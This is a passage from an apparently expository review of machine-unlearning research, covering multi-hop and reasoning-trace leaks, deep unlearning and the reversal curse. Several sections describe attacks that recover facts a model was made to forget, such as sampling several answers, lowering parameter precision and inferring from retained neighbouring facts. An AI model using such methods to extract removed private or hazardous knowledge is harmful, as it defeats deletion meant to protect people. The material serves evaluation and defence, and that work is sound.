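- **Two hops:** Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?
- **Three hops:** Who wrote the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel?

In every case the expected answer is the name the model should no longer give. Shah and colleagues sampled 100 questions of each kind and tested 12 unlearning methods on famous people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Llama-3.1-8B for the average and four of the methods. The last column shows how well the model still answered questions about retained facts one step from the forgotten ones, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is.

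| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Retained facts one step away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| NPO with retain training | 16.3 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 65.3 |
| DPO with retain training | 25.2 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 65.1 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

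Leaks increased with every added hop for all 12 methods, and also on Phi-4-mini and IBM's Granite 3.2. The original Llama model was already less accurate on three-hop questions, so the leaks are larger relative to its original accuracy. On average, the unlearned models kept 20% of their original accuracy on one-hop questions, 28% on two-hop questions and 40% on three-hop questions. A gap of 7 points on 100 questions would be weak evidence for a single method, but leaks rose with each hop in every case. Task vectors were the least effective at forgetting. This method trains a copy of the model on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters.

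The pattern is odd if the models reason in chains, because a model that gets from Jack Torrance to *The Shining* and from there to King can't, on average, succeed more often than it does when the question names *The Shining* directly. One possibility is that the model links Torrance directly to King, because many web pages mention both, and that unlearning didn't remove this link. The two-hop question would then be a one-hop question about a different fact. Another possibility is that the sets of questions differ in difficulty, since Shah and colleagues drew each set separately.

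They prefer an explanation based on where in the network the model finds the answer. They compared a one-hop question with a two-hop one using PatchScopes, a technique that translates a model's internal activations into words. For the one-hop question, the answer mostly emerged in the middle layers. For the two-hop question, the book emerged in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning damages the route that direct questions use and leaves the route through later layers intact. But they ran this analysis on the model before unlearning, so it shows that two routes exist, while the claim about which one unlearning damages is an inference. A section below covers the larger question of why a replacement stays local.

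Using other names for the entity in the middle of the two-hop chain raised the average leak rate from 27.0% to 29.4%. Prompting the models to solve the question step by step left the rate almost unchanged at 26.9%, so writing out the steps neither leaked more nor made the unlearning more effective.

The chained questions mostly don't change which methods look best. The ranking of the 12 methods correlated at 0.87 with their ranking on RWKU, an older benchmark about real people that has no chained questions. Developers may therefore not need chained questions to choose a method, but they would need them to know how much still leaks. None of the 12 methods trains the model to give an invented answer. The DPO here teaches it to say "I don't know", as in the study by Choi and colleagues. Shah and colleagues mention the version with invented answers but don't test it.

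### Six routes to a fact

Qian and colleagues test six routes to a fact, and a chain is only one of them. The table gives each route's standard name in logic and an example. The examples are lightly reworded from their data, except the pen name example, which is invented here.

| Type | How the answer follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | A leads to B and B leads to C, so A leads to C | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? (France, so Europe) |
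| Rule applied to a case (modus ponens) | All As are B, and this is an A | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? (Catching the Snitch) |
| Another name (Leibniz's law) | x and y are the same, so what holds for x holds for y | Where was "M. K. Rand", the pen name of Mara Ilves, born? |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | x belongs to A and also to B | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? (Both are owls) |
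| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | It is A or B, and it isn't A | If the Minister isn't Scrimgeour, who is it? (Fudge) |
| Backward reasoning (modus tollens) | All As are B, and this isn't a B | Every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and X won't. What follows? (X isn't his student) |

To build the questions, the researchers matched pairs of facts that fit one of these patterns and had GPT-4o write a question that never states the forgotten fact. A second model then split each question back into single facts, and they threw out questions whose parts didn't match the originals. A further check removed questions with more than one valid answer.

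Their score, forget quality, is the percentage drop in the model's accuracy after unlearning, relative to its accuracy before. A score of 100 means that accuracy fell to zero, 0 means that it didn't change, and a negative score means that it rose. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Other name | Shared property | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
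| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the sensitive points where an answer begins, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set.

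Qian and colleagues tested 18 pairings of model and method across three models (the others are Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B). Plain chains resisted forgetting more than direct questions did in 10 pairings and less in 8, a nearly even split. Shah and colleagues found a steady rise, but their chains end at the forgotten name. The chain in the Louis Joseph example starts with the forgotten fact and leads to something else, which may partly explain the difference.

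Accuracy on elimination questions survived unlearning more consistently. With gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, the model kept more of its accuracy on them than on direct questions in eight of nine comparisons, and the ninth was a tie. On Qwen3-14B, NPO reduced accuracy on elimination questions by less than 5%. An elimination question names one of the candidates, which narrows the search, so a model can answer correctly with much weaker knowledge than it would need to recall the fact without a hint.

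Correct answers to backward questions are harder to interpret as leaks. In the Dumbledore example, the question contains both premises, so a model that had never heard of Dumbledore could work out the conclusion. If many of the backward questions are like this one, NPO's low score of 26.8 shows that the model can still reason, which is what a developer would want. Qian and colleagues also have no comparison model that never learned the facts, so they can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing.

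The negative scores suggest that some of these numbers are noisy or that unlearning changed how the models answer in general, since attention shifting seems unlikely to have given Llama new facts. The text also reports a forget quality of 93.0 for PALU on Llama with MQuAKE, which is higher than any score in its row above. The text and the table may cover different sets of questions.

Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten answers with attacks that supply no new information. The simplest attack randomly sampled five answers instead of taking the single likeliest one, as the ordinary test does, and counted a success if any of the five was right. This recovered 49.2% of the direct answers and 59.1% of the indirect ones that Llama had lost under NPO, and the recovery rate was higher for indirect questions in 14 of the 18 pairings. Some of this recovery is probably luck, since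 a model with a one-in-five chance of guessing an answer will get it at least once in five tries about 67% of the time. Another attack stored the parameters at lower precision, which undid most of the effect of gradient ascent and NPO on Llama. Unlearning had changed each parameter so little that rounding often erased the change.

None of the six methods trains the model to give an invented answer, so this benchmark, like the other two, measures what happens when a model has not been taught a replacement for the old fact.

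### Leaks in the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning (often called the trace) can reveal a fact that the final answer leaves out. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, measured this with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that has 8 billion parameters. They applied RMU, the activation-scrambling method, to make it forget hazardous technical knowledge from the WMDP benchmark. They then gave each trace to another AI model, o3-mini, which sorted it into one of four categories:

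- the trace is irrelevant to the question,
- it adds knowledge relevant to the question or its answer,
- it correctly rules out a wrong option, or
- it indicates or supports the correct answer.

They counted the last three categories as leaks. Unlearning reduced the share of traces that leaked from 72.5% to 19.7%. The accuracy of the final answers fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, 31.2% of the traces still leaked after unlearning, although its final answers were no more accurate than the smaller model's.

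The 19.7% figure is better treated as an upper limit on how many traces gave the answer away. It includes traces that only mention something relevant, and Wang and colleagues had no model that never learned the material, so they don't know how often such a model's traces would fall into the same categories. The first category also includes nonsense traces, which count as successes. ShadowBench's count was stricter in one respect, since only the forgotten person's name qualified.

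Two simple fixes failed. Forcing the model to begin with an empty reasoning section only reduced the leaks to 18.9%, and penalising words such as "wait" and "but", which usually signal second thoughts, only reduced them to 19.6%. R²MU, which scrambles the activations on the reasoning as well as on the forget set, cut the leaks to 1.0% on the smaller model and 0% on the larger one. On its own, it also destroyed the smaller model's ability to reason, and the model scored zero on all three tests of mathematics and science. Adding a term that keeps the activations on a set of mathematical solutions close to their original values brought the average score back to 52.6%, almost exactly where it began.

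### Training a false chain of reasoning

R²MU only disrupts the reasoning, whereas *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) uses a two-stage method to train the model to reason its way to a false answer. Of the methods in these studies, this is the closest to substitution.

In the first, they prompt the original model to change the facts in the true answer, then work backwards to write coherent reasoning that leads to the new answer without using the forgotten knowledge. For Ilves, the model might invent "Porto" and then write a few sentences about a Portuguese childhood. Using the model itself keeps the invented text close to its normal style.

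In the second stage, they fine-tune the model on this invented reasoning and answer for a few warm-up rounds. After that, in each round, they ask the current model the same questions, take whatever it now produces as the bad example, and train it to prefer the invented version. The loss in round $t$ is

$$\ell^{t} = \mathbb{1}(t > T)\cdot \ell_{\text{SimPO}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{NLL}} + \omega\,\ell_{r}$$

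where $T$ is the number of warm-up rounds and $\mathbb{1}(t>T)$ is 0 during the warm-up and 1 afterwards. The middle term is ordinary fine-tuning on the invented text, which is the plain substitution objective, and the last is training on the retain set. SimPO pushes the probability of the invented text, adjusted for length, above that of the model's current output. Unlike the loss that Mekala and colleagues use, it doesn't compare the model with its state before unlearning, because that state still contains the fact. Fresh bad examples in each round let the training target leaks that appear along the way.

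Li and colleagues tested CiPO on private information about real public figures that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had memorised. They collected 260 questions and split them evenly between a forget set and a retain set. An AI judge scored how accurate the answers were and how much the reasoning leaked. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | True answers on forget set | Leaks in reasoning | True answers on retain set |
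|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Refusal, answer only | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with invented reasoning | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| R²MU | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| CiPO | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

CiPO has the best balance in this table, and it does not lower the score on the retain set. The problem is clearest with the refusal method that trains only the answer, where the model almost never gives the true answer but its reasoning still reveals much of it. On a second model, based on Qwen3-8B, CiPO again preserved far more of the retain-set knowledge than the other methods (0.74, compared with 0.78 for the original model). It scored 0.34 on the forget set and 0.48 for leaks in the reasoning.

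But these results don't support the abstract's description of CiPO as "completely removing knowledge" from the reasoning and the answer. The model still gives the true answer to about a third of the questions it was trained to answer falsely, and its reasoning leaks more than half as much as before. R²MU's leak score is nearly the same, 0.45, although the same method left only 1% of traces leaking in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The figures aren't comparable, because the two studies used different judges and different facts, and the leak score here is an average. Still, a low leak rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

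Li and colleagues also used R-TOFU, which adds written reasoning to the fictitious authors in TOFU. CiPO's scores for forgetting the reasoning ranged from 0.45 to 0.61, where 1 is complete forgetting and the original model scored about 0.05. It scored higher than R²MU on the two smaller forget sets but lower on the largest (0.45 against 0.57). Several rival methods scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even when the forget set was 1% of the data. These methods' scores nearly match those of a public version of the R-TOFU model that Li and colleagues had rejected because it was already broken. Any collapsed model would score about that low, so the match may be a coincidence, but the test on real people seems the safer comparison.

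Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. After the warm-up, which fine-tunes the model on invented reasoning and answers, the model showed almost no forgetting. Removing the preference term, which pushes down the model's current output, hurt forgetting more than removing any other part. So the preference term causes most of the forgetting, and the invented answer mainly provides a sensible replacement. The warm-up may have been too short to do more, but the results are discouraging for anyone who expects substitution alone to remove a fact from a model's reasoning.

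Li and colleagues report no results for chained questions, so it's unclear whether a CiPO model asked for the country of birth of the author of *The Salt Road* would reason through Porto or Tallinn. The invented reasoning could also add to the contradictions that Ye and colleagues describe, because it contains more made-up details than a one-word answer does. Such contradictions are hard to find when they span several relations and many training examples. If the reasoning for one question includes a Portuguese grandmother for Ilves and the reasoning for another includes a school she attended in Brazil, a chained question may draw on both details.

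## Can a replaced fact be worked out from the facts left alone?

Suppose developers have replaced Mara Ilves's birthplace, and the model now answers "Porto" however a user asks for it. Anyone can still infer the original from her twin brother's birthplace, which the developers left alone. The user learns from the model that he was born in Tallinn, and already knows that twins nearly always share a birthplace.

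Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned this problem into a definition. They treat the model's knowledge as a set of triples $K$ and add a set of rules $R$, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child". Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the deductive closure, $\Omega(K, R)$. If unlearning removes a set of facts $U$, then the target fact $k$ is

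- *superficially* unlearned if $k$ itself is gone but the rules can still derive it from the remaining facts,
- *deeply* unlearned if $k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$, so no rule can bring it back, and
- *minimally* deeply unlearned if, in addition, putting back any one of the removed facts would make $k$ derivable again.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the similar phrase "deep forgetting" differently, to mean suppressing every reasonable paraphrase.

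### One small family

Wu and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a fictitious couple, Camila Flores and Xavier Ross, and their son Wyatt. A slightly simplified version has five facts:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt (the target fact).
2. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
3. Xavier's child is Wyatt.
4. Camila's husband is Xavier.
5. Xavier's wife is Camila.

Facts 2 and 3 imply each other, and so do facts 4 and 5. Removing only fact 1 is superficial, because it follows from facts 2 and 4 by the rule above. Removing fact 2 as well doesn't help, since fact 3 restores it. Once fact 3 is also removed, the model retains only the marriage between Camila and Xavier, and nothing links either of them to Wyatt. The set {1, 2, 3} is therefore a deep unlearning set, and it is minimal because restoring any one of its facts brings back the target. The set {1, 4, 5} works equally well, deleting the marriage and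 keeping the facts about Wyatt's father. Removing all five facts is also deep, but it deletes more than necessary.

The definition does not rank the two minimal sets, although one removes the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father and the other removes the fact that a couple is married. The rule also does not always hold, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier relationship.

Wu and colleagues score a method with two numbers. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal set that the method removed:

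$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the method keeps. A method that removes facts 1 and 2 has a recall of 2/3 and an accuracy of 1. A method that removes everything has a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

### The cost of removing one fact deeply

Real databases had too many gaps for this test, so the researchers invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They wrote 48 rules for the family relationships and trained four models until the models had memorised the facts. Then they unlearned 55 relationships, one at a time, and varied the strength of each method. The table shows the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

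| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Harry Potter method (part of it) | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage. Removing most of a minimal set, which can contain more than ten facts, also removed at least 23% of the other facts in every case. Family relationships were lost most often. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the relationships.

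Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because the target can still be deduced at a recall of 0.8. Blocking every deduction requires removing a whole minimal set, which would make recall 1. Finding the best-matching minimal set can be computationally intractable, so Wu and colleagues sampled minimal sets at random. This introduces a smaller error in the other direction, since missing a set can only lower the measured recall.

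Two of the ten printed rules for "child" also look wrong. Read literally, one counts a son-in-law as a child and the other counts a daughter-in-law as one. This may be a misprint, but if the code contains the same rules, some of the "minimal" sets include facts that imply nothing about the target.

Wu and colleagues included the Harry Potter method among the four, but only as a rule for choosing the next token. They didn't write generic counterparts or fine-tune the model on them, so the test involved no replacement answers. The low scores come from a known limitation of the method, which doesn't penalize tokens that the extra training fails to make likelier. Even multiplying the penalty by a hundred million therefore made no difference.

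*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) provides better evidence on the Harry Potter method. It measures how recall of a fact relates to the fact's entanglement with the rest of the model's knowledge, in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models recalled more entangled facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations were weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33) after the Harry Potter method, and negative (−0.14 to −0.25) after gradient ascent with a term that limits side effects. So well-connected facts tended to survive the Harry Potter method, which is the closer of the two to substitution. The correlations after unlearning explain about a tenth of the variation at most, and they don't show that the models recovered any fact by deduction.

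### When the inference is only likely

The twin brother doesn't fit this framework very well. In the invented families, children usually share a birthplace with a parent, but all 48 rules concern family relationships, so the framework counts a birthplace as safely forgotten even when anyone could guess it from a parent's. Adding a rule that twins share a birthplace would wrongly treat the shared birthplace as certain.

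A developer can block a strict deduction by removing one premise, but removing one clue may only weaken a likely inference. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Ilves's surname alone puts the odds that she was born in Tallinn at 1 to 2, and that the model also knows three things about her: her twin was born there, her mother worked in a Tallinn hospital that year, and her first school was in Tallinn. If these clues are independent and multiply the odds by 99, 6 and 4, the probability of Tallinn is 99.9%. Deleting the twin's birthplace lowers it only to 92%, and deleting the mother's job as well still leaves 67%. With all three deleted, the surname alone leaves it at 33%. A developer therefore needs a threshold for how much certainty is too much, and no list of rules will cover every clue.

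Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, replace the fixed rules with a judge. Their threshold is a number $\gamma$, and a method succeeds if the judge's score for how strongly the remaining facts support the target is no higher than $\gamma$. In practice, the test works like this:

1. Start from the subject of the target fact and look up nearby entities in YAGO3-10, a public database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia.
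2. Ask the unlearned model whether each possible relation between two entities holds, with the options yes, no and unknown.
3. Keep a fact if the model answers yes and its uncertainty, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ over the three options, is at most 1 bit. Move on from the new entities, for up to three steps.
4. Keep only the facts on a path from the subject to the object, and give them to OpenAI's o4-mini with their uncertainties. It rates from 0 to 5 how well they support the target, using no outside knowledge.

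Since raw probabilities can be misleading, Wei and colleagues rescaled them so that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. They also checked the judge against three PhD students on 50 graphs and found a strong correlation. The judge and the human raters both made mistakes. One student gave a 0 to a graph of 47 facts that contained the target itself. On another graph, the judge gave a 1 and the human rater a 4, but the rater's chain put a North Carolina county inside one of its own towns. The instructions treat everything the model believes as true, so a true fact can get support from false ones.

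The researchers used five methods to make Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B forget 200 facts each, and tested 40 combinations of model, method and training format. They measured forgetting as the relative fall in the judge's rating, where 0 means no change and 1 means no support is left. An ordinary test, which gives the judge only the target and the model's confidence in it, overstated forgetting in nearly every combination. The graph-based score was at least 20% lower than the ordinary one in 33 of the 40 combinations, and at least 30% lower in 27.

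Those percentages need some care, because many of the methods had hardly forgotten anything to begin with. The table shows a selection.

| Model and method | Ordinary score | Graph-based score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO, trained on sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.989 |
| Llama, NPO, trained on questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| Qwen, NegGrad+, trained on sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |
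| Llama, SCRUB, trained on questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 |
| Qwen, SCRUB, trained on questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.607 |

NegGrad+ works much like GradDiff, and SCRUB trains a copy of the model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set. In the first row, the score was already poor before it fell 94% to almost nothing. Of all 40 combinations, only those in the second and third rows scored above 0.5 on the ordinary test and left at least 80% of neighbouring answers unchanged. There the ordinary test overstated forgetting by 0.11 and 0.17, a real gap but much smaller than the headline suggests. The method nearest to substitution, which trains the model on random tokens in place of the true answer, never scored above 0.18 on the ordinary test.

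Some of the recovered facts were also just restatements of facts the model kept. After unlearning, Llama no longer confirmed that Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C., but it still confirmed that he worked there. In another case, the judge inferred that the firm B+H Architects created a Toronto office complex because the model associated the firm with a property company that owned the complex. But an architect can be known for working with a company without having designed all its buildings. The judge is also given the target fact at the start, so it only has to confirm it. A user who doesn't know the answer would have to find the right building among many, so the test probably overstates what such a user could recover.

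Wei and colleagues found that unlearning looked more effective when they kept only facts about which the model was more certain, because this removed supporting paths from the graph. But the 1-bit limit admits some facts to which the model gives a probability of only one half, so part of the support from less certain facts may be guesswork.

### Searching for the supporting facts and cutting them

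If a model can still work out a replaced fact from neighbouring facts, the obvious remedy is to remove some of those too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces DUMIC, a method for choosing which ones. (This is a different team from the one that built R²MU.) DUMIC has three stages.

The first is a search. The developer asks the model for facts related to the subject and collects the entities it mentions. A tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words, adds entities that seem to be represented in the activations but don't appear in the answer. The developer then asks the model how each new entity relates to the current one, and continues until a path reaches the object or gets too long. Another AI model checks whether the facts on each path together support the target, and the developer discards paths that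 fail or that contain facts the model doesn't reliably recall.

The last stage solves a minimum-cut problem, a standard problem in graph theory. Each remaining fact has a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and the algorithm finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path. For Ilves, suppose there are two paths to Tallinn:

- her brother is her twin (0.95), and he was born in Tallinn (0.60), or
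- she attended a certain school (0.50), and it is in Tallinn (0.90).

The cut with the lowest total weight, 1.10, removes the brother's birthplace and her school. The developer adds both facts to the forget set and runs any existing unlearning method on it. The model's confidence in a fact is a convenient but rough measure of the fact's value. Using it tends to remove obscure facts, and the brother may care about his own birthplace much more than the model's confidence suggests.

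Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, which are much larger than the models in the earlier studies. They built a graph of 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books. For each model, they chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. The table averages their results over five suppression methods. A path score of 1 means that unlearning broke every supporting path, and the other columns show how many neighbouring answers stayed the same.

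| Forget set | Path score, Qwen | Neighbours unchanged, Qwen | Path score, Gemma | Neighbours unchanged, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Removing every supporting fact with gradient ascent or NPO reduced Gemma's scores on neighbouring answers and on a set of reasoning tasks to zero. The minimum cut avoided this. On Gemma it broke noticeably more paths than unlearning the targets alone and left neighbouring facts almost intact, though average reasoning scores fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Qwen lost more neighbouring answers, about one in ten.

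Some of Qwen's gain came from more training, since the minimum cut raised the forget set from 100 examples to 236. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set to 236 examples, its average path score rose from 0.76 to 0.84, which is about half the improvement. The larger targets-only set also left more neighbouring answers intact (0.87 compared with 0.79).

Unlearning the targets alone broke surprisingly many of Qwen's supporting paths, possibly because the targets support each other. The 100 most connected facts in Harry Potter are likely to involve the same few families, so "Ron and Ginny are siblings" could be both a target and a step towards another target. An ordinary request to remove one fact about one person wouldn't benefit from this overlap. The method also worked less well with more targets. Its average path score on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200,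 perhaps because the search found fewer of the paths for the less connected facts.

A cut can only block the paths that the search finds. With the Jacobian lens, the search found at least one valid path for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, while a search of the reference graph found paths for every target. A bigger gap is that the path score depends only on the supporting facts. Wang and colleagues don't report whether a person or a model could still work out the target after the cut. They also don't test substitution, which would require the developer to invent a new birthplace for the brother as well, or have the model refuse to give one.

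*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) describes a softer alternative to cutting, which spreads a graded amount of unlearning from the target to related examples one or two steps away. *GONE* (2026) offers a way to test such methods on real facts, using Wikidata chains such as film to director to country.

### Is an inference from retained facts a leak?

One objection is that anyone can look up the brother's birthplace in an encyclopedia and draw the same conclusion without a language model. Deleting the birthplace from the model would then protect Ilves very little and make the model worse at answering questions about him. This objection applies especially to the test by Wei and colleagues, because it looks for supporting facts in a public database. They reasonably argue that an attacker also has to start from commonly known entities, but this means the test mostly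 measures inferences the public could already make.

Deep unlearning also conflicts with the standard ideal of a model retrained without the forget set. If the forget set contains the pages that mention Ilves's birthplace, and his twin brother's biography stays in the retain set, the retrained model would still learn where the brother was born. When prompted to guess Ilves's birthplace, it would probably output Tallinn, and so fail a test of deep unlearning even though it was never trained on the target fact.

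The stricter standard is easiest to justify when the supporting facts aren't public. If the model learned the brother's birthplace from a leaked medical file, keeping it gives users something they couldn't have looked up. The stricter standard also makes sense when the developer wants to keep the model from giving an answer however it gets there, as with instructions for making a weapon. Removing the instructions achieves little if the model can reconstruct them from chemistry. Even when the facts are public, a model can collect scattered clues in seconds that would take a person days to find, and the effort of finding them may have been a private individual's only real protection.

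For a birthplace, it seems most sensible to judge a leak by what the model's answer depends on. If a user asks where the brother was born and the model answers "Tallinn", that isn't a leak, because the answer would be the same if the model had no information about Mara. If a user asks where Mara was born and the model infers Tallinn from her brother's birthplace, the answer reveals the target fact and is a leak in the ordinary sense. But a retrained model might give the same answer, so the unlearning method should be judged only on how much more its model leaks than the retrained one. Where nobody can train such a model, a simpler check is to remove the brother's birthplace as well and ask about Mara again. If the model still answers "Tallinn", it probably didn't infer it from his birthplace.

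Substitution has a drawback that refusal doesn't. If a model declines to give Ilves's birthplace but says her brother was born in Tallinn, the user can reasonably guess that she was born there too. If the model instead says she was born in Porto, the user also has a reason to suspect that one of the answers is invented.

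## Why does a replacement stay local?

Someone who came to believe that Mara Ilves was born in Porto would also conclude that she was born in Portugal, but fine-tuning a model to say "Porto" doesn't reliably change its answer about the country. Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations: the training covers too few contexts, models learn facts in only one direction, a multi-hop question retrieves the fact from a different part of the network, well-connected facts are harder to dislodge, and the change stays tied to the wording of the training examples. Most of the evidence comes from suppression, refusal training, fact editing or models that hadn't unlearned anything. Apart from Eldan and Russinovich's own tests, only the work on well-connected facts tests a form of substitution.

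### What the training touches

The Harry Potter method keeps the original names in the input text and changes only the words that the model learns to predict. In one passage that Eldan and Russinovich print, about Hermione, Ron and Harry, the model learns to predict "Jack" in place of "Harry" and "gaze" in place of "wands". The model has already read "Hermione" and "Ron" by the time it gets to "Jack", so it learns the generic word as a continuation of a text full of Potter names.

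The original names have to stay for the method to work as intended. Eldan and Russinovich considered changing the name inside the model, so that "Harry" would mean the same as "Jon", but rejected the idea because a user could swap the names in the prompt and translate the answer back. They also had to deal with repeated names, since a naive version would teach the model that Harry introduces himself as Jon. The loss therefore counts only the first appearance of a replaced term in each 512-token block.

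The effect is strong on a prompt that names Potter. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to 0.08 in 80 training steps and was reported as zero after 120, while the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. The labels taken from the translated passages caused most of the forgetting. Alone, they could match the full method's low familiarity score, with some loss of general ability. Marking down the tokens that the Potter-heavy copy favours did much less alone, and it failed on prompts as simple as "Harry Potter's best friends are". So the part of the method that causes most of the forgetting also ties it to contexts containing the names.

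Eldan and Russinovich warned about the opposite side effect, that the model might also forget the Wikipedia article about the books. They suggested retraining it on such material afterwards.

In the Ilves example, developers fine-tune the model on "Where was Mara Ilves born?" with the answer "Porto". The table lists the links a model might have learned about her.

| Link | Text that uses it | Does the training loss cover it? |
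|---|---|---|
| Ilves → Tallinn | "Mara Ilves was born in" | Yes, and it pushes towards Porto |
| Ilves → Estonia | "Mara Ilves is a novelist from" | No |
| Tallinn → Ilves | "Novelists born in Tallinn include" | No |
| *The Salt Road* → Ilves | "*The Salt Road* is a novel by" | No |
| *The Salt Road* → Tallinn | "The author of *The Salt Road* was born in" | No |
| Her brother → Tallinn | "Her twin brother was born in" | No |
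| Tallinn → Estonia | "Tallinn is the capital of" | No, and it should survive |

These other links can still change, because each update alters parameters that many predictions share, but the loss doesn't push them towards Porto or Portugal. The link from Ilves to Estonia matters most for chained questions. Pages about a novelist usually give her nationality, so a model can get from "Ilves" to "Estonia" without passing through Tallinn. It may therefore answer the apparently two-hop question "In which country was Mara Ilves born?" from a single fact that nobody replaced.

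Training on a whole biography, as the Harry Potter method would, covers more of these links because it mentions her nationality and her books. It still misses contexts outside the biography, such as a list of people born in Tallinn. The Potter training probably missed lists of fictional schools in the same way.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model that learns a fact in one order often can't produce it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", with 30 wordings of each. When the training text put the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 correctly answered 96.7% of new questions in the same order, but only 0.1% of questions that gave the name and asked for the description. When the training text put the name first, accuracy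 was 50.0% in the same order and 0.0% in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the data. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra examples of other facts in both orders made no difference.

The training loss suggests why. For the sentence "Mara Ilves was born in Porto", a model that reads from left to right minimises

$$-\log p(\text{Mara Ilves}) - \log p(\text{was born in}\mid \text{Mara Ilves}) - \log p(\text{Porto}\mid \text{Mara Ilves was born in})$$

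and fine-tuning on a question and its answer usually counts only the term for the answer. None of these terms involves the probability of "Mara Ilves" after a text that mentions Porto or Tallinn.

Substitution therefore has two problems with reverse questions. The new link doesn't form, so the model won't name Ilves when a user asks which novelist was born in Porto. The old link may also survive, so the model may still name her when the user asks about Tallinn, and only this is a leak. Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are evidence about the new link, since the people they invented had no old one. The best evidence on the old link comes from Peleg and colleagues, who put reverse questions to models trained on direct questions only. After two of the suppression methods, these questions still recovered most of the facts. Fact editors, which do install a new answer, have a similar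 weakness. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) reports that most of them did badly on reverse questions, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that an edit can succeed in the forward direction and leave reverse retrieval unchanged. None of these studies tests substitution as a way to make a model forget.

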